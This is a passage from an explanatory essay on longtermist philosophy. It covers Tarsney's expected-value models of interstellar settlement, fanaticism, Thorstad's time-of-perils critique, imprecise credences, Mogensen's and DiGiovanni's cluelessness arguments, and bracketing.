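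For cubic growth, take r = 10<sup>−5</sup>, or one event per 100,000 years. By year 300,000, settlers have travelled 30,000 light years and occupy about 2.5 billion stars, which produce 7.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> units of value annually. There is a 5% chance that no nullifying event has happened yet. Multiplying by that and by p leaves 0.074 units for this single year. To add up all the years, we can use the fact that the integral of t<sup>3</sup>e<sup>−rt</sup> from zero to infinity is 6/r<sup>4</sup>. The stars are then worth about

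3.32 × 10<sup>−16</sup> / r<sup>4</sup> = 33,200 units.

Because r is raised to the fourth power, a rate ten times lower makes the option ten thousand times more valuable. This holds only while the settlers are inside the Milky Way, which they finish settling after 1.3 million years. Stars are much sparser beyond it, so growth slows for a while.

| r, per year | Cubic growth (units) | Steady state (units) |
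|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−2</sup> | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 450 billion | 1.19 |

The cubic growth model breaks even at r ≈ 1.35 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, or one event in about 7,400 years (a 1.3% chance per century). Tarsney considers this towards the high end of plausible long-run rates. The steady state model's threshold of one event in 83 million years seems far too demanding to him, since another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth more often than that.

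But the steady state result depends heavily on the very low value of p. Suppose $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as Earth does now. The break-even rate then rises to 0.006 a year, or a 45% chance of a nullifying event each century. So the case for longtermism doesn't strictly depend on interstellar settlement, but without it, the case requires much better evidence that the money will reduce the risk.

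### Small credences and fanaticism

So far each calculation has used a single value for every input. Nobody knows the true values, and Tarsney argues that someone who maximises expected value must average over the possibilities. He proposes minimum credences that he thinks any reasonable person should have in the more favourable possibilities, rather than specifying a full probability distribution for each input.

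He suggests a credence of at least one in a thousand that humanity will settle other stars if it survives the next millennium. Given that it does, he suggests at least one in a thousand that r is no higher than 10<sup>−6</sup>. The joint credence is one in a million, and in that case the cubic growth model gives 47.4 million units. The expected value is therefore at least

10<sup>−6</sup> × 47.4 million ≈ 47 units,

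even if every other possibility contributes nothing. The longtermist option now wins easily, although the person doing the calculation is 99.9% sure that humanity will never settle the stars.

Larger payoffs raise the expected value even more. In Tarsney's Dyson spheres scenario, future people surround stars with structures that capture their energy to run simulated minds, as many as 10<sup>25</sup> per star. Giving this scenario a credence of one in a million, on top of the other two assumptions, raises the expected value to about 160 billion units.

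The drawback is fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. The payoff in the 47-unit calculation requires that the foundation's money be what saves humanity and that the favourable assumptions about the future be true. The probability of both is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup>. Many people who accept expected value in ordinary decisions would refuse to give up 10,000 healthy life years for so small a chance.

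Tarsney suggests measuring the problem roughly by discarding the best and worst outcomes of each option, starting with the most extreme, and seeing how much probability has to go before the ranking changes. With his cautious inputs, discarding a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup> or less might be enough for the longtermist option to lose its lead. Someone who puts p at 10<sup>−7</sup>, and thinks each of the favourable assumptions more likely than not, might have to discard 10<sup>−8</sup> or more before the ranking changes. In a theory Tarsney has developed, whether we may ignore small probabilities depends on how uncertain we are about the value of everything our choice doesn't affect. He regards his own example as borderline by that theory.

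An estimate of p high enough to ease the worry about fanaticism may also make longtermism unnecessary for choosing between these two options, though the far future could still contain most of the value. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry point out in a 2022 critique of the paper that extinction would be terrible for people alive today. If seven billion people would each lose 40 years of life, preventing extinction would save 280 billion healthy life years. With p at 10<sup>−7</sup>, that is worth 28,000 healthy life years in expectation, nearly three times as much as public health, before counting anyone not yet born. With Tarsney's own p, it is worth about two days.

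Tarsney thinks longtermism survives this version of the epistemic challenge if one maximises expected value without reservation, but that for people who distrust tiny probabilities, the answer depends on empirical beliefs about which reasonable people differ. He also thinks there is some reason to be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions. At r = 10<sup>−5</sup>, for example, 99% of the expected value arrives within about the first million years.

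Preventing extinction does better in the models than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo reforms, or achieve them anyway if we don't. Greaves and Tarsney likewise say that extinction has a clear "lock-in" mechanism, while most other ways of improving the far future depend on more speculative causal chains.

### Will the danger pass?

If today's risks continued forever, the longtermist option would usually have the lower expected value. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, or about 0.0018 a year. That is more than ten times the break-even rate in the cubic growth model. Longtermists who accept such estimates usually believe in a "time of perils", a limited period of high risk followed by lasting safety. Tarsney's constant r is compatible with this, because it applies only after the first thousand years.

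Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows how much depends on that belief. He starts from a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r (now per century). The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) / r.

With a risk of 20%, this is only four centuries' worth of value. Suppose we cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, we gain two percentage points of survival, and surviving is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If the risk is 2%, we gain 0.2 percentage points, and surviving is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. The gains are equal because a higher risk gives us more to prevent but shortens the expected future by the same factor.

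If value grows over time, a higher risk per century makes reducing this century's risk less valuable. With cubic growth starting now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60v when the risk is 20% per century and 75 million v when it is 0.2%. People who argue both that extinction is likely and that preventing it has astronomical value therefore have to assume that the risk will fall soon.

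Thorstad calculates how the value of reducing risk now depends on how far and how soon the risk later falls. He assumes that the risk is 20% per century for N centuries and then drops permanently. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v when N is 2, 27v when N is 10, and 0.1v when N is 50, which is no more than in the simple model. If the later risk is 1%, the cut is worth less than 2v even when N is 2.

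He then argues that none of the usual reasons for expecting such a drop is strong enough:

- **Wisdom.** Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser as its powers increase. Thorstad replies that they do not explain how this would cut the risk by orders of magnitude. For example, nations might neglect existential risk because each cares only about its own people. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of them has now.
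- **Wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would spend more on safety, so that risk would first rise and then fall. Thorstad objects that his model blames consumption for the risk, whereas most pessimists blame technology, and that it assumes societies spend their resources optimally.
- **Space.** Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand per century. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection against an engineered pandemic or a hostile artificial intelligence.

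These are good objections to confidence in a short time of perils, but they leave out an important possibility. Advanced artificial intelligence could end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage the risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility but sets it aside. *Time of perils*, a 2022 entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Carl Shulman's view that several technological developments will together bring the risk close to zero within a few centuries.

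The economic argument has also improved. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, treat technology as a source of danger. They find that faster progress can still lower cumulative risk, by bringing forward new safety technologies and by making a wealthier planner more willing to pay for safety. This answers Thorstad's complaint about consumption, but the wealth effect relies on a planner, and real governments may not behave like one.

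A different reply is that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who says that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes means high stakes in expectation. Thorstad's own figures support this, since a 1% credence in the 160v case contributes 1.6v, sixteen times the value in the simple model. Acting on a 1% chance isn't fanatical, but if that 1% is multiplied by a small credence in space settlement and another in very large populations, the argument again rests on tiny probabilities.

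Uncertainty about r has a similar effect even if the true rate never changes. Suppose you think r is equally likely to be 10<sup>−3</sup> or 10<sup>−6</sup> a year. At the higher rate, the chance of going 10,000 years without a nullifying event is only about one in 22,000, so if none has occurred by then you should be almost certain that the lower rate is correct. The discount rate you apply therefore falls over time.

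### What the models leave out

Friedman and colleagues object that Tarsney starts to model persistence only after the effect has lasted a thousand years. Formally, p covers the gap, since it is the change in the probability of surviving that long. But the labour calculation leaves out what might go wrong in between. If the risk stays at 20% per century, a one-point gain in the percentage chance of surviving this century shrinks to 0.13 of a point by the end of the tenth. The calculation also rests on the assumption that the money does more good than harm, so it doesn't establish that p is positive.

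The size of the future population is another weak point. *High risk, low reward* warns that demographers expect the human population to shrink, and that only a civilisation unusually intent on expansion would set out in every direction. In the discussion of Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility is unlikely to last, because natural selection favours people who have more children. He added that some people already want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Present birth rates do seem a poor guide to the next million years, but they are still a reason not to assume that people will fill whatever space is available.

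In these models, Tarsney also assumes that a surviving civilisation would be good. His minimum credences include the very good Dyson spheres scenario, but he has to assume that settled stars have non-negative average value in all the less favourable cases. Friedman and colleagues point out that settlers might take factory farming with them, or run simulations full of suffering. A scenario as bad as the Dyson spheres scenario is good would cancel out Tarsney's ordinary scenario of 300 million people per star even if it were only 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> times as likely. Friedman and colleagues still expect the good possibilities to outweigh the bad ones, so they don't think this overturns his result.

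Tarsney answers that the expected value would be close to zero only if good and bad futures balanced almost perfectly, which would be a strange coincidence. That is a reason to doubt that the value is zero, but not a reason to think it is positive. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may be largely or completely ignorant of the long-term future's net value, and that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. Complete ignorance seems too strong, since people generally try to make their own lives go well. Partial ignorance weakens the longtermist case less than one might expect. In the cubic growth model with r = 10<sup>−5</sup>, the longtermist option would still be worth 33 units if the average value of a settled star were a thousandth of Tarsney's figure, but not if that average were negative.

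All of this assumes that a reasonable person can assign a probability to each possibility. Tarsney proposes a probability of at least one in a million for the Dyson spheres scenario, but one of the paper's reviewers suggested that it might be as low as 10<sup>−1000</sup>. Tarsney thinks the reviewer's figure is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The disagreement is important because the scenario can decide the comparison at Tarsney's probability but adds practically nothing to the expected value at the reviewer's. He names imprecise credences and unawareness among the problems his models leave out, and suspects that longtermism may fare worse once they are included.

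## Imprecise probabilities and unawareness (2016–2026)

Tarsney's models require a precise probability for every possibility, even one as speculative as the Dyson spheres scenario. Some philosophers deny that a rational person should assign a single probability in such cases.

Suppose a project will either save a million lives or cost a million, and p is the probability that it saves them. Its expected value in lives is

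p × 1,000,000 − (1 − p) × 1,000,000 = (2p − 1) × 1,000,000.

The project's expected value is a gain of 2,000 lives if p is 0.501 and a loss of 2,000 if p is 0.499, while the alternative saves one life for certain. On the orthodox Bayesian view, as Greaves presents it, rationality requires a precise credence, so you settle on one by whatever means and choose the option with the higher expected value. Two people with the same evidence may settle on different credences and choose differently, but on this view neither has a rational basis for feeling uneasy.

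*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) rejects this answer, arguing that picking 0.501 over 0.499 is arbitrary and that a range of probabilities reflects poor evidence better than a single one does. On this view, a person has imprecise credences, meaning that their state of belief is a set of probability functions, each of which gives every possibility a precise probability. If p ranges from 0.49 to 0.51, the project's expected value runs from −20,000 to +20,000 lives, so we cannot rank the project against saving one life.

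This differs from a tie, where saving one more life would make the project the better option. Here, one more life only moves the range to between −19,999 and +20,001, and we still cannot rank the two options.

Ignorance sometimes calls for a precise credence rather than a range, however. For example, an urn might hold coins in pairs, one biased towards its black side and the other equally biased towards its grey side. If you draw a coin at random, you do not know its bias, but your credence that it will land black should be exactly 1/2 because the possibilities are symmetrical. Simple cluelessness has the same symmetry. The argument for imprecision applies to complex cluelessness, where the reasons on each side differ in kind.

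### Three criteria of permissibility

The rule of maximising expected value doesn't tell us what to do when an option has many expected values. Greaves considers three ways to extend it:

| Criterion | When an act is permissible | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set | Both options are permissible |
| Restrictive | No alternative has a higher expected value on any function in the set | Neither option is permissible |
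| Supervaluational | Definitely permissible if it is best on every function, definitely impermissible if it is best on none, otherwise indeterminate | It is indeterminate whether either option is permissible |

She asks which of these explains the discomfort people feel when they are clueless. Having to choose arbitrarily is not enough to explain it. Buridan's ass starves between two equally good piles of hay, but most of us would happily pick one. The liberal criterion allows both the project and the single life, so choosing between them is like choosing between the piles of hay.

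The restrictive criterion turns the choice into a moral dilemma, though unlike in the usual dilemmas, neither option need involve anything abhorrent, such as killing. If all we know is that both options are wrong, we may as well pick at random again.

Greaves finds the supervaluational criterion the most promising. On this criterion, an agent who wants to act permissibly has to choose a definite action even though there is no definite fact about which actions are permissible. This seems closer to the donor's predicament than to that of Buridan's donkey, which has to choose between two equally good options.

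She isn't sure that imprecise credences explain would-be donors' discomfort, since most people live happily with the same arbitrariness in everyday choices, such as whether to give up caffeine. The discomfort may have an unrelated source.

### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, turns these ideas against the priorities of effective altruists. (Mogensen published the paper in *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021.) He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. In 2013 it let Miles Scott, who had finished treatment for leukaemia, spend a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco, at a cost to the city of about $105,000. An average wish costs about $7,500, whereas nets save a young child's life for about $4,500. To effective altruists, the choice looks easy. Mogensen argues as follows:

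1. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible long-run effects.
2. The evidence about these effects is so incomplete and conflicting that our credences should be imprecise, and spread widely enough that at least one function in the set favours Make-A-Wish.
3. A rational person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function. This is the maximality rule, and it permits the same acts as Greaves's liberal criterion.
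4. So someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. Nor need they prefer Make-A-Wish.

Mogensen's first step relies on the kind of arithmetic longtermists use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated, from a conservative estimate of the future population, that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. For the second, Mogensen adds to Greaves's doubts about malaria nets. Some studies find that families respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children, enough to offset the lives saved, while others find a smaller response. A larger population may produce more inventions but also more environmental damage, and either could slightly change the risk of extinction.

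The argument is also a problem for longtermists. Mogensen sees no good evidence that projects aimed at the far future achieve their ultimate aims, and no prospect of getting any, because nobody can wait to observe the results. He expects that the maximality rule will not require anyone to support such projects either.

He admits that he cannot prove the second step. There is no accepted theory of how widely credences should spread given the evidence, so he appeals to intuition and argues that the burden of proof is on those who disagree. These arguments are weak support for a claim about one function in a set, since a single eccentric function is enough to undo the ranking.

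One objection to the maximality rule is that it can permit an option that is not best on any probability function in the set. Suppose there are only two functions. Option A saves ten lives on the first and none on the second, B does the reverse, and C saves four on both. C is not best on either function, but the rule permits it because neither A nor B beats it on both. A stricter rule would allow only options that are best on at least one function, and this might exclude Make-A-Wish. If nets rank below Make-A-Wish on some function because they worsen overpopulation, a family-planning charity presumably ranks above both. Mogensen replies that many sensible-looking programmes have failed or done harm, so a reliable remedy may not exist. Even if one does, the stricter rule would not necessarily put nets first, because the family-planning charity would still be permissible.

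The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different problem, which involves two bets offered in quick succession. One pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The other pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees $5. If your credence in the claim runs from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet has an expected value between −$5 and $10, so the maximality rule lets you refuse both, missing the guaranteed $5. If you plan ahead, judging each option by its lowest expected value avoids this, but that rule requires you to act as if the worst estimate were always correct. Mogensen thinks no rival rule is better overall.

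He concludes only that we cannot rule out the maximality rule. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities but does not know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty.

### Greaves and MacAskill's replies

In their paper on strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that their probabilities are arbitrary. But they hold that a credence can be unreasonable even if there is no watertight argument against it. For example, they consider it unreasonable to combine an expectation of only 10<sup>14</sup> future people with a 0.001% risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence and a belief that $1 billion would reduce this risk by only 0.001% of its size. On these estimates, the money would save 10,000 lives in expectation, or 0.001 per $100, compared with 0.025 for bed nets.

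Even for imprecise credences, they doubt that any reasonable set of probability functions includes one this pessimistic, though they are more confident that it is unreasonable as a precise credence.

This reply addresses the size of the benefit, but Mogensen's worry also concerns its sign. He needs only one reasonable probability function on which the work does more harm than good. Greaves and MacAskill say elsewhere in the paper that it would be too pessimistic to insist that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But a defender of imprecise credences only has to regard this pessimistic view as one of those that the evidence allows.

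Greaves and MacAskill also consider ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. This preference need not favour nets over safety work, because an altruist should care about the ambiguity of the state of the world, not of their own contribution to it. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. Adding a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black guarantees you $100, while adding a bet on the 50–50 urn does not. Estimates of humanity's near-term risk of extinction already run from about 1% to 50%, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes the world more ambiguous. In any case, they think ambiguity aversion is irrational.

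### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would never have considered the benefits of science. We are probably missing something just as important. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* criticises Mogensen for leaving out this problem, known as unawareness, because undiscovered considerations should make our credences even less precise.

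Greaves and MacAskill think unawareness requires no deep change to expected value reasoning. Thinking of a new distinction might change our estimates, but so might any new information, and we can choose rationally without it. We can represent the possibilities we have missed by adding a "catch-all" state to our model. And if we haven't thought of the best options, that doesn't undermine our estimates for the options we have thought of.

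Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the problem is much more fundamental, because any precise value we give the catch-all is arbitrary. Under ordinary uncertainty, we know which outcomes we are weighing, but the catch-all contains outcomes we cannot describe. Even the outcomes we can name, such as a takeover by artificial intelligence, cover futures that differ enormously in value. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) therefore replaces expected value with "unawareness-inclusive expected value", the range of results we get by evaluating the vague outcomes in every plausible way. One strategy is better than another only if it does better under every one of these evaluations.

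DiGiovanni sets out the full argument in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (2026). An impartial altruist is justified in preferring one action to another only if they have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Someone whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason, and no reason to think the actions have equal expected value. DiGiovanni argues that our understanding of consequences across the whole future is that coarse, and that we therefore have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

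DiGiovanni's conclusion goes further than Mogensen's. It removes the impartial case for malaria nets as well as for preventing extinction, and DiGiovanni doubts that saving resources for later generations avoids the problem. Other reasons for acting remain, such as honesty and compassion.

A natural response to cluelessness is that unknown good and bad effects cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new possibility should change what we expect of the others, which breaks the symmetry. This isn't enough by itself, because learning a coin's bias would also change your credence in heads, yet 1/2 can be the right credence until you learn it. He argues more convincingly that past discoveries have already broken the symmetry. People who try to do good impartially have repeatedly found considerations that reverse their conclusions, and the hypotheses that occur to them are a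 biased sample, perhaps because they notice the interesting ones. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, one of several replies from 2026, uses habitat destruction to show how easily an estimated effect can switch between good and bad. We don't know whether destroying habitats is good or bad for welfare, because we don't know whether the wild animals' lives would have been worth living. The paper's solution is to deny that impartial reasons must rest on an estimate of total welfare.

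Ordinary decisions also involve possibilities we have not thought of, yet we are not clueless about all of these decisions. DiGiovanni answers that we can trust our judgement where we understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded in similar cases, and that neither condition holds for the far future. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where trustworthy guesses end and cluelessness begins. DiGiovanni's test is whether the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The test is reasonable, but applying it also takes judgement, and people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

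Gregory Lewis argues that our guesses deserve some trust because people do better than chance when forecasting hard geopolitical questions. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that people do similarly well when judging total consequences. Like the trials that Bernard studied, this forecasting record raises the question of how far results over years can support claims about millennia.

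Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered up to $50,000 for a decisive answer to DiGiovanni. In the comments, Arepo argued that every belief ultimately rests on something arbitrary, so arbitrariness cannot be a special objection to precise credences. DiGiovanni maintained that having no reason to pick one number over many others is a strong objection to picking it. The competition drew 76 essays, but the judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, did not award the large prize. Because all three had written on cluelessness themselves, their decision shows little about whether others should be persuaded.

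Two of the winning essays nonetheless found ways to get some guidance from imprecise credences:

- **Randomising.** In the example with options A, B and C, tossing a coin between A and B saves five lives in expectation on both functions, while C saves four. So there is a reason to prefer the coin toss to C, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is too sweeping. One judge accepted the logic but gave little weight to options that are best on one function and may be terrible on others.
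- **Degrees.** Magnus Vinding proposed grading preferences instead of demanding unanimity. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the project that may save or cost a million lives, this favours the single certain life by 1/20,000, which is practically no preference. But if p runs from 0.495 to 0.515, it favours the project by about a half. The answer therefore depends on the exact ends of a range that nobody can locate exactly.

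Critics such as Richard Yetter Chappell think some comparisons are so obvious that we should reject any argument against them. DiGiovanni's conclusion implies that we have no impartial reason to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to a hypothetical "For Malaria Foundation" that spreads the disease. He replies that we cannot simply see which action has the better total consequences, and that compassion still gives us a reason not to spread malaria. But much of the impartial case against spreading it seems to come from the victims, whose interests are clear.

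### Setting aside what we cannot judge

Bracketing tries to respect this intuition while still judging acts by their consequences. Kollin and colleagues propose basing decisions on the effects about which we are not clueless. In a version of their example, a donation to nets is worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and a donation to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future people get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 with Make-A-Wish and anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 with nets. The total expected value is then

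Make-A-Wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

Nets: between −60 and 30.

We cannot rank the totals, or say which donation is better for future people. If we set future people aside, nets win by 10 to 1. (Kollin and colleagues start the range for nets at 0.3, which gives a total between −60 and 15. But nets are then never better for future people than Make-A-Wish and usually worse, so by their own definitions we are not clueless about future people, and bracketing gives no verdict.)

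There are two versions of the theory. Bottom-up bracketing removes each individual for whom we cannot say which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups for which we can rank the options, and follows their verdict if they agree. The versions come apart in this case, where we have no idea how likely either state is:

| | State 1: benefits to Ann, Bob and Cat | State 2: benefits to Ann, Bob and Cat |
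|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Option B produces a total of 20 in either state, and A produces 11. But we cannot say which is better for Bob or for Cat, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Ann and chooses A. Top-down bracketing chooses B, because we can rank the options for the whole group. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. One prize-winning essay defended the bottom-up version, on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people, not totals.

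Both versions can produce cycles, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking might accept a series of trades that left them with less than they started with. Kollin and colleagues respond by extending the theory to sequences of choices, and they show that the extended version avoids this outcome.

DiGiovanni, a co-author of the paper, has a more serious doubt because the way we divide up the effects seems arbitrary. If we treat Bob and Cat as a single unit, bottom-up bracketing favors B instead. Kollin and colleagues allow the units to be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. Regions may work better when our choices affect who will exist. A finer division can also bring cluelessness back. If nets are clearly better for some future people and clearly worse for others, but we cannot compare the totals, we can no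 longer set those people aside one by one.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term projects over long-term ones. It does not treat future people as less important, since it would also ignore an effect next week if we were clueless about it. But it may undervalue research into the far future, because the main benefits of that research could be among the effects we set aside. Under bracketing, work to prevent extinction may still be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, as long as we are not clueless about whether the money reduces the risk.
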